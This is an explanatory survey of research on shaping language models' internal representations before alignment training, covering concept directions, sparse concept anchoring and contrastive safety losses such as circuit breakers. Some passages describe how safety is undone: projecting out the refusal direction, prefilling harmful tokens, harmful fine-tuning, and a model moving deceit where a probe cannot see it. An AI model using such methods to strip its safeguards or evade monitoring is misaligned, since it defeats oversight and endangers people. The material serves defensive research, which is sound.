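# Shaping a language model's internal representations before alignment training

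## Why shape representations before alignment training

Developers train a language model in phases. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across hundreds of billions of words or more. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. One part of post-training, alignment training, teaches the model to behave as intended, for example by refusing to help with a crime. By that point the model already encodes toxicity, deceit, flattery and much else in internal patterns of numbers that nobody designed. Some researchers try to shape those patterns before alignment training by adding terms to the training objective, restricting which parts of the network learn from which examples, or changing the training text. Most direct tests so far have used models much smaller than commercial assistants, from a colour-compressing network with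 a few hundred parameters to language models with about seven billion.

### From text to activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 medium, a small, old model that researchers still study, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 medium), each with two parts. The first part, a set of attention heads, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores the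 final vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, and a representation is the vector of activations at a given layer and token.

One piece of algebra helps with what follows. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

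MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The dot product x · kᵢ is large when the residual stream x points the same way as the key. The function σ lets large values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron therefore adds its value vector to the stream only when the stream lies in the region its key defines.

### Concepts as directions

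A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* to find a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and a truthfulness direction from true and false statements.

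Training a linear probe on the activations gives a similar result. The probe is a simple classifier with one weight for each activation value. Lee and colleagues used 561,808 online comments, and their probe recognised toxic ones with 94% accuracy from the last layer of GPT-2 medium. This accuracy shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests that second point. Researchers change the activations while the model is writing and watch the output. Adding a multiple of the direction r to an activation h strengthens the concept. Projecting the direction out removes it:

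h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one, r̂ · h measures how far the activation extends along it, and the subtraction removes that component. A cruder version subtracts a fixed amount. When Lee and colleagues did this with their probe's direction, the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

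That small loss occurs because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. This arrangement is known as superposition. An edit along one direction therefore also changes activations along others, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, projecting out the first removes a quarter (0.5²) of the strength of an activation along the second. At a cosine of 0.1, it removes one per cent. Researchers call this overlap entanglement and have a formal measure for it. Much of the interest in early shaping comes from the hope of reducing entanglement for the few concepts that matter to safety.

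### Which phases come before alignment training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the order and rough proportions of the training stages. The team pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of better text, with a fresh learning rate and room for longer documents. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations (2.15 million of them), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers.

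Pretraining and midtraining both count as "before alignment training". Researchers disagree about whether midtraining is a separate stage, but the distinction matters in practice because a developer can repeat midtraining on an existing model without paying for pretraining again. Supervised fine-tuning counts as alignment training because about 150,000 of the conversations in this recipe were safety examples.

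### What alignment training leaves in place

The modern case for acting early began with two results from 2024. Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, however, and the value vectors that promote toxic words were still there. DPO had bypassed them through tiny changes across many layers, which together shifted the residual stream out of the regions that activate the toxic neurons. To check this, the researchers enlarged those regions by multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss in text prediction.

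The other result comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared the aligned and unaligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B token by token on harmful answers and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. An unaligned Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when an answer already contained a few harmful tokens, aligned models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

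Later work supports the toxicity result in outline but explains the mechanism differently. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models of up to eight billion parameters and found that the toxic neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which push toward toxicity instead. The value vectors again barely changed. DPO therefore leaves the original components largely intact, but the earlier explanation, that training learned to avoid a few toxic neurons, was too simple.

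In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain shallowness by the fact that an unaligned model can already finish a refusal once it has begun one. Training adjusts parameters in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of them. If the model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of that prediction is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so training on late tokens changes the model very little. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rise to a high level but not close to one, so the theorem describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallowness to a fading training signal, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

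However, a model can internally represent an answer as harmful even while producing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and probes the activations there. These activations cleanly separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation improves as the answer continues. The model's alignment training had not connected this signal to a refusal midway through an answer.

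Newer studies extend the persistence finding well beyond toxicity:

- Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still steered the finished assistant. They were not finished themselves: the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final form.
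- Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads undid 69% to 92% of these switches. The heads exist before alignment training. About 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no hints in them, were enough to make an unaligned Llama model fall for hints in chat format, and the last stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons.
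- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds the mechanism in the unaligned Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry the user's opinion.
- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature in the pretrained GPT-4o, a much larger model. Activating it artificially makes the model misbehave.

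In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalise from evidence of this kind, proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one. They are unsure how complete this account is or how it depends on scale and training.

Post-training mostly reuses a model's existing representations, but it does change some of them. Du and colleagues found that factual knowledge is stored in almost the same places before and after post-training, and that a truthfulness probe trained on the unaligned Llama-3.1-8B works about as well on the aligned version. The refusal direction did not carry over, so alignment training had created or reoriented it. Projecting the aligned model's own refusal direction out of its activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while projecting out the unaligned model's direction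 left them at 95%. The effects of alignment training also vary with the algorithm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods and found that they shift representations in different ways, with some making preferences easier to separate linearly.

The first of these statements gives a reason to shape representations early. If alignment training mostly works with existing parts, the quality of those parts limits how cleanly it can work. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* adds a second reason, the finding that networks become harder to reorganise after critical learning periods early in training. The argument has a gap, though, because the structures that persisted in these studies arose from text prediction, which kept reinforcing them. A structure that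 a developer imposes through an extra penalty may no longer be reinforced once the penalty stops, so its persistence needs to be tested separately.

### Precision, durability and generalization

Advocates of early shaping tend to run three claims together.

Precision means that a later intervention changes the target behaviour and little else. Researchers can test this by varying the intervention's strength in a shaped model and an otherwise identical unshaped one, then plotting the reduction in bad behaviour against the loss of general ability. If shaping improves precision, the shaped model should lose less ability for the same reduction in bad behaviour. Li and colleagues ran roughly this test on one-billion-parameter models at three steering strengths. Little overlap between two directions, or a highly accurate probe, is only indirect evidence of precision.

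Durability is how hard the result is to undo, measured by the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs, in examples, steps or compute, to restore the behaviour. The baseline is poor. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Measuring only at the end would hide how quickly the rate rose. The amount of safety training each model had to begin with also matters. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models with more safety training lost it faster at first, and that this rebound grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

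Generalization means behaving well in situations the shaping didn't cover, so testing it requires held-out cases. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions about AI conduct, generated training documents for 2,671 of them and held out the other 1,503. Training on documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the covered questions but had no effect on the held-out ones.

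A method can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and precision may even reduce durability. For example, the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B controls refusal very precisely, so anyone with the weights can turn refusal off with a single projection.

All three measurements should be made after post-training, because the effects of early shaping may not appear until then. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model that had seen text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of its values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. After fine-tuning that tied the assistant to the persona, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. Early shaping here made alignment training more effective but did not replace it.

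### Four places to intervene

Developers can shape activations directly by adding an extra term, called a regularizer, to the prediction loss L. The model then minimises L + λR(h), where R penalises activations h that lack the desired arrangement and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The colour experiment in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* used this method to pull activations for "red" towards a chosen point. The method needs labels for the concept, though noisy ones were enough in that toy setting.

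Developers can instead modify the gradients. The loss stays the same, but a rule determines which parameters each example may update, so that a dangerous skill, for example, is learned in a part of the network that developers can later delete. This method also needs labels, and it controls where in the network learning happens but not the geometry of the resulting representations.

Changing the training text is the least invasive option. A developer adds, removes or labels documents and leaves the training algorithm alone. This gives the developer only indirect control, because ordinary training still determines what representation the model learns.

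The last target is the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. Near a minimum, a small parameter change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Where H is small, the loss is flat, and later training can move the parameters somewhat without damaging what the model has learned. A developer might want the loss to be flat around a safeguard, and to be shaped around a removed capability so that an attacker's fine-tuning makes slow progress. Curvature mainly affects durability, and a model with favourable curvature can still have badly entangled concepts.

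## Placing a concept at a chosen direction

The most direct way to keep a concept from becoming entangled with others is to choose its direction before training starts, then keep the other concepts away from it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) presents a method for doing this with very few labels. It fixes the directions of one or two concepts and leaves the rest of the space to ordinary training, whereas older concept bottleneck models force a whole layer to consist of named concepts.

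The published experiments use an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Each input is a colour, given as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and the compressed version has four or five numbers. Red stands for a concept that a developer might later want to suppress or delete.

### The loss, term by term

The network first computes a compressed vector z and rescales it to length one:

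ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Rescaling every representation to length one places it on the surface of a sphere, so two representations can differ only in direction, and their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Rescaling also removes one degree of freedom, so three colour channels need at least four dimensions. The project's first version, described in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, penalized lengths other than one instead of rescaling.

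The total loss adds two kinds of regularizer to the reconstruction error:

L = L_task + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ λ_c Ω_c

The separation term Ω_sep applies to every pair of examples in a batch of size B (64 in these experiments):

Ω_sep = [1 / B(B − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

The large exponent makes the term push near-identical representations apart while having almost no effect on how far orange sits from red. Two colours with a cosine of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contribute 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.00003. With an exponent of 2, the pair at 0.9 would contribute 0.81, and the term would push all colours toward right angles with one another, which would destroy the gradation between them.

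The remaining terms, Ω_c, position particular concepts. The anchor term pulls labelled examples toward a fixed unit vector v̂, which for red is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0):

Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v̂

It is 0 for an example that points exactly along the anchor, 1 for one at right angles to it, and 2 for one that points the opposite way.

Some concepts have no single direction. Hue runs in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and needs at least a plane. For these the developer chooses a set of dimensions D and penalizes whatever part of the vector lies outside it:

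Ω_subspace = Σ_{i∉D} ẑᵢ²

Training can then arrange the concept in any way inside D. Both terms also have a repulsive version. The anti-anchor, max(0, ẑ · v̂), penalizes any representation within 90 degrees of a chosen direction, and the anti-subspace, Σ_{i∈D} ẑᵢ², penalizes any use of the chosen dimensions. These versions need no labels because they apply to every example.

Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels for red deliberately unreliable, to imitate the automatic labelling of web text. Each time a colour comes up, it receives the label with probability

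0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red therefore gets its label 8% of the time, a mid-orange 0.8% of the time and yellow almost never. About 83 of the 96,064 examples in a whole run had labels, or 0.09%. This low percentage makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the training data contain only 512 distinct colours. Each colour comes up nearly 190 times, and pure red has its label about 15 of those times. A text corpus doesn't usually repeat its examples of a rare concept this often.

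### Clearing a dimension before filling it

The attractive and repulsive terms conflict over red itself. Suppose pure red has cosine c with its anchor. It incurs the anchor penalty λₐ(1 − c) on the 8% of occasions when it has a label, and the anti-subspace penalty λᵣc² every time. On average that makes

0.08 λₐ(1 − c) + λᵣc²

which is smallest at c = 0.04 λₐ/λᵣ. Leaving the reconstruction error aside, red settles fully on its axis only if the anchor's weight is at least 25 times the repulsion's. Repulsion that weak would do little to keep other colours off the axis early on, when the network is deciding where everything goes.

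The solution is to vary the weights of the loss terms during training. In the experiment that reserves a dimension for red, the anti-subspace term starts strong and empties the dimension. The anchor takes over at around step 200 of 1,500 and pulls red into the cleared space, and by step 750 the repulsion from the anti-subspace term has fallen almost to zero. Even the simpler experiments, with no repulsion, needed a varying weight: the anchor's weight peaked in mid-training and then fell so that training could focus on reconstruction. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the geometry change.

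That is easy with a network that trains in minutes. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a companion post that answers common criticisms, says the schedule has ten pairs of step and weight and that language models will probably need something similarly complex. The post acknowledges that anchoring lengthened training, since 96,064 examples is a lot for such a simple task, but predicts a modest overhead in larger models, where the anchored concepts would be a much smaller fraction of the whole.

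### Suppressing red and deleting it

Once red sits at a known place, there are two ways to remove it. Suppression is temporary: it projects red's direction out of the activations, as researchers also do with directions they find after training. For pure red this leaves almost nothing, and the decoder has to fall back on its built-in biases. If those produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for red should be

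⅓[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = ¼

The measured error was 0.28. The ¼ that the paper calls a theoretical bound is a prediction that depends on the shade of grey. The trained decoder produced a dark grey, and solid black would have given an error of ⅓.

Geometry also predicts the effect on colours near red. A colour whose representation has cosine c with the anchor loses a component of length c. If the decoder is roughly linear nearby, its output moves by an amount proportional to c, so the squared error should grow as c². In the measurements, the square of each colour's similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error (R² = 0.99). Error rose somewhat for orange and did not rise for lime or purple.

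Deletion is permanent. It sets to zero the encoder weights and bias that write to red's dimension, along with the decoder weights that read from it. The rescaling step still follows, and this changes the outcome. Pure red has only tiny components left in the other dimensions, and rescaling inflates them into a full-length vector that points somewhere arbitrary. If the resulting colour (r, g, b) is equally likely to fall anywhere in the colour cube, the expected error is

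⅓(E[(1 − r)²] + E[g²] + E[b²]) = ⅓(⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓

In the experiment with a reserved dimension, the measured error was 0.34, close to the predicted ⅓. This is good evidence that red is gone, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because a network that always answered black would also have an error of ⅓.

| Change in reconstruction error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|
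| Anchor only, suppression | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, deletion | +0.33 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | +0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, deletion | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, deleting red ruined cyan as well, because the network had placed cyan, red's opposite, at the other end of the same axis, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). Suppression spared cyan because its full formula acts only where the alignment with red is positive, whereas setting a weight to zero removes both ends of the axis.

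The first repair, an anti-anchor, failed. According to the project notebook *Experiment 2.9*, it kept colours away from the cyan end, but deletion then removed far more than red, perhaps because the network was too small to satisfy all the constraints at once. The version that worked left cyan intact. It had a fifth dimension, a second hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder, and two repulsive terms, one for the whole red dimension and one for the direction opposite red.

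The same approach worked for a concept that needs two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to a plane and then deleted both of its dimensions, which removed hue from the network but left brightness. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four vivid colours among their standard test colours, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

### How typical the headline models are

For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks from different random starting points, and the table reports only one of them. They kept the networks that no other network beat on all three of reconstruction, organization and selectivity, then chose the most selective of these. Selectivity is how closely the damage to each colour follows its similarity to red, measured by R².

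Choosing the best of the 60 runs hardly matters for suppression, where the runs averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the chosen network scored 0.99. It matters more for deletion, where they averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and the chosen network scored 0.98. Developers can't train a large language model 60 times and keep the best, so with a single run they could easily get a much less selective deletion.

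Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the wider spread for deletion to the rescaling step, which unreliably redistributes whatever is left after the deletion. Fraser has since reported, in an update for the project's funders on Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring* page, that choosing in advance where deleted colours should go solved the problem in a few further experiments.

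These results do not support the companion post's claim that geometry alone bounds the side effects of deletion. The researchers derived the c² rule for suppression, but for deletion they found that error rose with the cube of similarity and proposed an explanation afterwards. Their advance prediction for deletion therefore covers pure red but not similar colours.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

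In 2026 Fraser began testing whether anchoring carries over from autoencoders to transformers. An autoencoder passes all its information through one narrow layer, whereas a transformer has many layers and a separate activation vector for each token. The test model is a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional states, all rescaled to length one. It learns a small language for mixing colours, which has a vocabulary of 216 colours and lines such as "red + blue = purple".

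Without any anchoring, this model learned the arrangement of the colours from the equations alone, well enough for a linear probe to recover the red, green and blue values of a colour the probe had not been fitted on. However, no colour pointed along any particular axis. This is expected in 64 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√64, or 0.125. A developer can therefore assign a concept to an axis without displacing anything already there.

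The labels were coarser than before. Each one marked a whole equation as containing red but did not identify the token responsible, much as a real label might mark a paragraph as being about protein synthesis. About 0.12% of training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labels and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

Red moved to its assigned axis, and colour-mixing accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. But the pull was much too broad because it applied equally to every token in a labelled line, so the plus sign, the equals sign and the other colour also moved toward "red". Other colours also generally drifted toward the anchor until Fraser restored the anti-subspace term.

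To narrow the pull, Fraser replaced the plain average over tokens with a soft minimum called mellowmax. If dᵢ is the distance of token i from the anchor and n is the number of tokens, the penalty for a line is

−(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(−ω dᵢ)]

where ω sets how sharply the function favours the smallest distance. Each token's share of the pull is then proportional to exp(−ω dᵢ). Take a line of five tokens, one at distance 0.2 and four at distance 1, with ω = 2. The closest token receives 55% of the pull and the others 11% each, compared with 20% each under a plain average. As the closest token moves nearer, its share grows.

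This worked even though the model isn't told which token is the right one. According to Manifund, the pull settled on the red colour in each line, even when it could be on either side of the plus sign. But the concentration must stay gentle, because only the softest setting preserved a smooth gradation from red to not-red in every run. Fraser's last survey of the settings also found that half the training was enough and that the anchor didn't need a schedule. The repulsion still needed one, because constant repulsion with the same total strength spoiled the gradation.

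Fraser fixed the hypotheses for all six anchored experiments before running them and reports that several failed, which makes the positive results more believable. Those results show that a developer can train a transformer to represent a concept along a chosen direction. They don't directly test control, because at the time of the report Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in these models. *SCA2*, the project's code repository, describes the next steps: anchoring an operation such as addition, suppressing it, and checking whether a model can lose the ability to complete an equation but still judge whether a finished one is true. The equivalent in an assistant would be recognising a harmful behaviour without being able to produce it.

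Even if that succeeds, extending the method to deceit would be a long way off, because deceit lacks colour's tidy geometry and indisputable labels. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research organisation Timaeus, recommended the project to a funder on Manifund but worried that it would reach small language models too late and then move to large ones too soon. He was also wary of going straight to concepts as abstract as deception. Fraser answered that a failure in a toy language is easier to interpret, and now plans to try sentiment, formality and refusal before any safety target.

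### Training on an interpretability signal

Many safety researchers distrust any method that trains on a model's internals. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects deceit, training can lower the probe's reading by moving the deceit to a part of the internals that the probe does not measure. The model is then still deceitful, but the probe no longer detects it. For this reason, critics of anchoring have called it "the most forbidden technique".

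*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that the method adds no gradient against representing any concept. If the model represents red, the training signal pushes it to do so at the chosen direction.

The anchor term's penalty on a labelled example falls as the example's representation shows more red on the chosen axis, so training rewards making red visible there. This is less true of the repulsive terms, which push every example off the axis, including the 92% of pure reds without a label, and so give the network a temporary reason to encode red elsewhere. The effect did not last in the autoencoder, since deleting the axis later destroyed red completely, but a larger model has more places to put a second copy.

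The anchor penalty depends on where an activation points, not on whether the model uses it. Even without any incentive to hide the concept, a network could satisfy the penalty by activating the red axis while using a copy of red in other dimensions to mix colours. The original objection also applies in full if developers later penalize activity along the anchored direction during alignment training, because that would reward the model for moving the concept away from that direction.

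### Risks in larger models

Such a copy could arise in a transformer in several ways. Information from before the anchored layer can flow past it in the residual stream, and attention can retrieve the concept again from an earlier token. Partial alignment also leaves room for a copy, because a state with a cosine of 0.8 to the anchor still has a component of length 0.6 in the other dimensions, which is enough to encode a colour. Fraser and Wielopolski list this kind of bypass among their open questions. Fraser's probes could still decode all the colours about as well after anchoring as before, which is consistent with the model having a copy or not having one. Projecting out the anchored direction and testing whether the model can still mix red would settle the question.

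Predicting side effects from angles also requires the rest of the network to respond to a change roughly in proportion to its size. Hewitt (2026) casts doubt on this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Using common language models, Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer toward one task but steer toward an unrelated third task when added together. Anchoring might make a model respond more proportionally near the chosen directions, but that needs testing, and a c² rule from a two-layer decoder is only weak evidence for it.

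When a developer anchors many concepts at once, related concepts conflict. Suppose deceit and manipulation are anchored at right angles, and a document has both labels. The two penalties together are smallest when the document's representation has a cosine of 0.71 with each anchor, so it can never fully align with either. Giving the two concepts a shared subspace would avoid the conflict, but then neither could be removed without the other. Reserving dimensions also reduces the model's capacity, because a dimension that holds only one concept can't be used for superposition. Reserving a few dozen would hardly matter in a model with thousands of dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski have not measured how many anchors a model can have before its performance drops.

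The last risk is that a model might relearn a deleted concept. In the original proposal on Manifund, Fraser hoped that removing a cleanly separated concept could be "highly resistant to capability recovery", enough to make even openly released models safer. The later paper is more cautious and suggests that clean separation may help an attacker. After deletion, red inputs produce unusually short vectors before the rescaling step, because most of their length lay along the deleted axis. Anyone with the weights can look for inputs that produce such short vectors, learn from them what the developer removed, and retrain the model on them. Cutting the dimension out of the network altogether would leave no empty dimension to find, but Fraser and Wielopolski expect the deleted concept to leave detectable traces in the remaining dimensions. They did not try to retrain a network on red after deleting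 it, so how quickly the network would relearn it is unknown.

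## Contrastive losses that pull safe and harmful text apart

Contrastive losses specify only which examples' representations should be close together and which should be far apart. The developer doesn't choose a direction for the concept, as in anchoring, but lets training determine it. This suits a concept like harmfulness, because a developer can usually label examples as safe or harmful without knowing how their representations should be arranged. So far, safety researchers have mostly used these losses to repair models that had already gone through alignment training.

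### Triplets and InfoNCE

The triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) used to train a face-recognition network, compares three examples at a time: a reference example a, a positive example p from the same class and a negative example n from another class. (The usual name for a is the "anchor", which has nothing to do with anchoring a concept.) If f(x) is the representation of x, rescaled to length one, the loss is

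max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

The margin m sets how much farther away the negative has to be than the positive.

Suppose a is a request for bomb-making instructions, p a request for help with poisoning someone, and n the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. If a has a cosine of 0.7 with p and 0.8 with n, the squared distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the harmless question is closer to a than the poisoning request is. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, and training moves p closer to a and n farther away. Once the squared distances reach 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is −0.4, so the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. Most possible triplets already have zero loss, so the FaceNet researchers had to select hard ones.

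InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), compares one positive x⁺ with many negatives at once:

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ)) ]

This is the ordinary classification loss for picking the positive from a set of candidates. A lower temperature τ concentrates the loss more strongly on the closest negatives. For example, suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.8 and two negatives have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the positive gets 62% of the probability and the loss is 0.48. At τ = 0.1, it gets 99% and the loss is almost zero, so training shifts to negatives that are harder to tell from the positive.

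InfoNCE needs no human labels, since two crops of one image can serve as a positive pair. A supervised version treats any two examples with the same label as a positive pair, and a developer would use this version with the labels "safe" and "harmful".

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the label-free loss optimizes. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

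−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E_x log E_x⁻ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)

where E is an average over the data. The first term is smallest when the two members of every positive pair have the same representation. Wang and Isola call this alignment, in a sense unrelated to alignment training. The second is smallest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity and which preserves as much information about the inputs as possible. With a finite dataset no network can achieve both perfectly, so training settles on a compromise.

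Wang and Isola also trained networks on two simpler measures, the average distance between positives and the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs, and matched or beat InfoNCE's results. The second measure has much the same effect as the separation term used in anchoring. They point out that minimizing the average dot product would not work, because any arrangement centred on zero minimizes it equally well. For example, half the examples could sit at one pole and half at the opposite pole, with no differences left within either half.

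### Circuit breaking as a contrastive loss

The best-known safety method of this family was not originally called contrastive. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from two chat models that had already learned to refuse, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They froze one copy of each model and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) in a second copy. If h is the frozen model's representation of a text and h′ is the trained model's, the loss is max(0, cos(h, h′)) for harmful text and ‖h − h′‖ for harmless text.

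At the start, the two representations are identical, so their cosine is 1. Training turns the harmful ones until they are at right angles to their original directions, then stops. The later layers can no longer continue the harmful text, so the model tends to produce gibberish. Since a well-aligned model refuses most harmful requests, the researchers often deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer, which brought out the representations they wanted to change.

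The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral, with almost no change in conversational ability. Shallow alignment is weakest when the attacker writes the opening of the harmful answer. Under that attack, Llama's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, showed that the circuit-breaking term is a contrastive loss. DrLIM, an early contrastive loss, pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they reach a distance m, with a penalty of max(0, m − d) for a dissimilar pair at distance d. Setting d = 1 − cos(h, h′) and m = 1 turns that penalty into max(0, cos(h, h′)), which is the circuit-breaking term. Unusually, each pair consists of the same text represented in the old model and the new one. Circuit breaking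 never compares a harmful text with a harmless one, so its loss doesn't directly separate the two kinds.

The triplet defence that Simko and colleagues built adds this comparison. Let c be the average of the new harmful representations in a batch. The two main terms are

max(0, d(h′_harm, c) − d(h′_harm, h_harm) + m₁)

max(0, d(h′_safe, h_safe) − d(h′_safe, c) + m₂)

The first term moves harmful representations away from their old positions and gathers them around c. The second keeps harmless representations near their old positions and away from c. A third term keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original. In one variant, a small attack network inserted at a random layer learns to force harmful answers, and the defence then also trains on the activations this network produces, using them as hard negatives.

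The researchers used this method to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, again after alignment training, on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. They compared the method with circuit breaking and with RepBend, a related method from *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) that uses straight-line distance to push unsafe representations away.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Text attack succeeds | Embedding attack succeeds (HarmBench) | Embedding attack succeeds (StrongREJECT) | Maths accuracy |
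|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

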